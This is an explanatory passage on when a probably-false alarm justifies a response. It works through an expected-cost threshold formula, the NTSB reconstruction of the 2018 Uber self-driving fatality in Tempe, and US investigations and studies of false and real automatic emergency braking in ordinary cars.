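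Even an alarm that is probably false can justify a response if the possible loss is large enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the output is wrong, given the alarm. Let $C$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $L$ the loss that acting would prevent if the alarm is real. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and an expected benefit of $pL$. It is worthwhile when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

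If $L$ is 50 times $C$, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so an alarm with 4% precision is worth acting on. Out of 100 such alarms, 96 are false and cost 96$C$ in total, but the other 4 prevent a loss of 200$C$.

| Loss prevented, compared with the cost of a false alarm | Act if the probability of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

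$L$, the loss that acting would prevent, can be much smaller than the whole loss. If braking would halve the harm from a collision, $L$ is half the harm. $L$ also shrinks the later the alarm comes, because there is less room to brake. So when a monitor waits for more evidence, $p$ may become more certain while $L$ falls.

Different responses to the same alarm have different thresholds. Easing off the accelerator does little harm if the alarm is false, so a car can do that when the probability of error is low and brake hard only on stronger evidence. The formula also requires the probability for the particular alarm, which may be well above or below the monitor's average precision. And $C$ can rise with the number of false alarms. One needless stop is annoying, but after twenty a driver may switch the system off and lose the benefit of its real alarms.

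### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system did in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

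The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept detecting her, but the system never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
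| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and the record of where it had been. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the record from before the change, so it kept losing the evidence that the object was moving sideways towards the car's lane. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, as most do. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

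The repeated label changes could have raised an alarm about four seconds before the impact if the car had checked that an object keeps its class, as in Hekmatnejad and colleagues' list of requirements. A useful response would have been to keep the old positions and slow down until the label settled. Uber's ability to use such an alarm would have depended on how often labels changed harmlessly on other drives, since slowing down for every change might have made the car unusable.

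At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding off braking for one second to allow time for the system to check the hazard and find another path, or for the human operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when this period began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

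After the delay, if braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed could still prevent the collision, the system would do so. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In terms of the formula, the design treated $L$ as almost zero once a collision was unavoidable, even though hitting someone at a lower speed does less harm. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

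The delay made things worse, but a rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that, because of its earlier errors, the system had already lost its best chance to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was just under 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber's limits allowed a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds, it had little more than 20 metres left. That was too short to stop, and braking then under the same limits would have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 to 10 km/h.

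The Volvo also came with a second monitor, its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and no rule determined which system's brake commands took priority. Volvo later simulated its system in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked.

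That left the operator as the fallback. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. A person who rarely needs to intervene is therefore a weak fallback for an emergency that lasts about a second.

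Uber changed each of these parts after the crash. The system now kept an object's history when its label changed, and it braked to make unavoidable collisions less severe. Volvo's safety systems stayed on, and a second operator rode in the car.

### False braking in ordinary cars

Uber was right that false alarms can be dangerous, as reports about ordinary cars show, but the danger depends on how the car responds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, investigated complaints that Tesla's driver-assistance features slowed the car for no visible reason. NHTSA (2026) counted 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars from 2021 and 2022 but identified no collisions. The cars typically lost 16 to 32 km/h over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator.

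Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Many complaints described sunny roads with shadows, where radar might have provided an independent check. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but noted that closing it was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

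Automatic emergency braking, which was not involved in those cases, brakes hard when it predicts a crash, and its false alarms appear to do more harm. Carrier Management (2024) reported on an investigation of around 3 million Honda vehicles, including the CR-V and Accord, in which NHTSA linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to possible false activations. NHTSA had 475 reports, including three of crashes, when it moved a separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport to a more detailed stage. These reports concern a suspected defect, so some incidents may have had other causes, and other false activations surely went unreported.

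The benefits are also large. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness*, which covers model years 2015 to 2023 and draws on data from 98 million vehicles, found that emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes in half. A follow-up analysis from MITRE found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. These figures already count any rear-end crashes that false braking caused in the equipped cars, so on that measure the systems prevent far more harm than they cause. A particular car model can still have unusually frequent or severe false alarms that don't show up in the average.

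A new US standard requires automatic emergency braking to activate at up to 145 km/h. Both kinds of error become harder to avoid at higher speeds. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs about 100 metres to stop from 145 km/h, but only 25 metres from half that speed. The system must therefore decide at four times the distance, where a pedestrian looks a quarter as tall to the camera. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. Preliminary tests had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light, and the agency asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.
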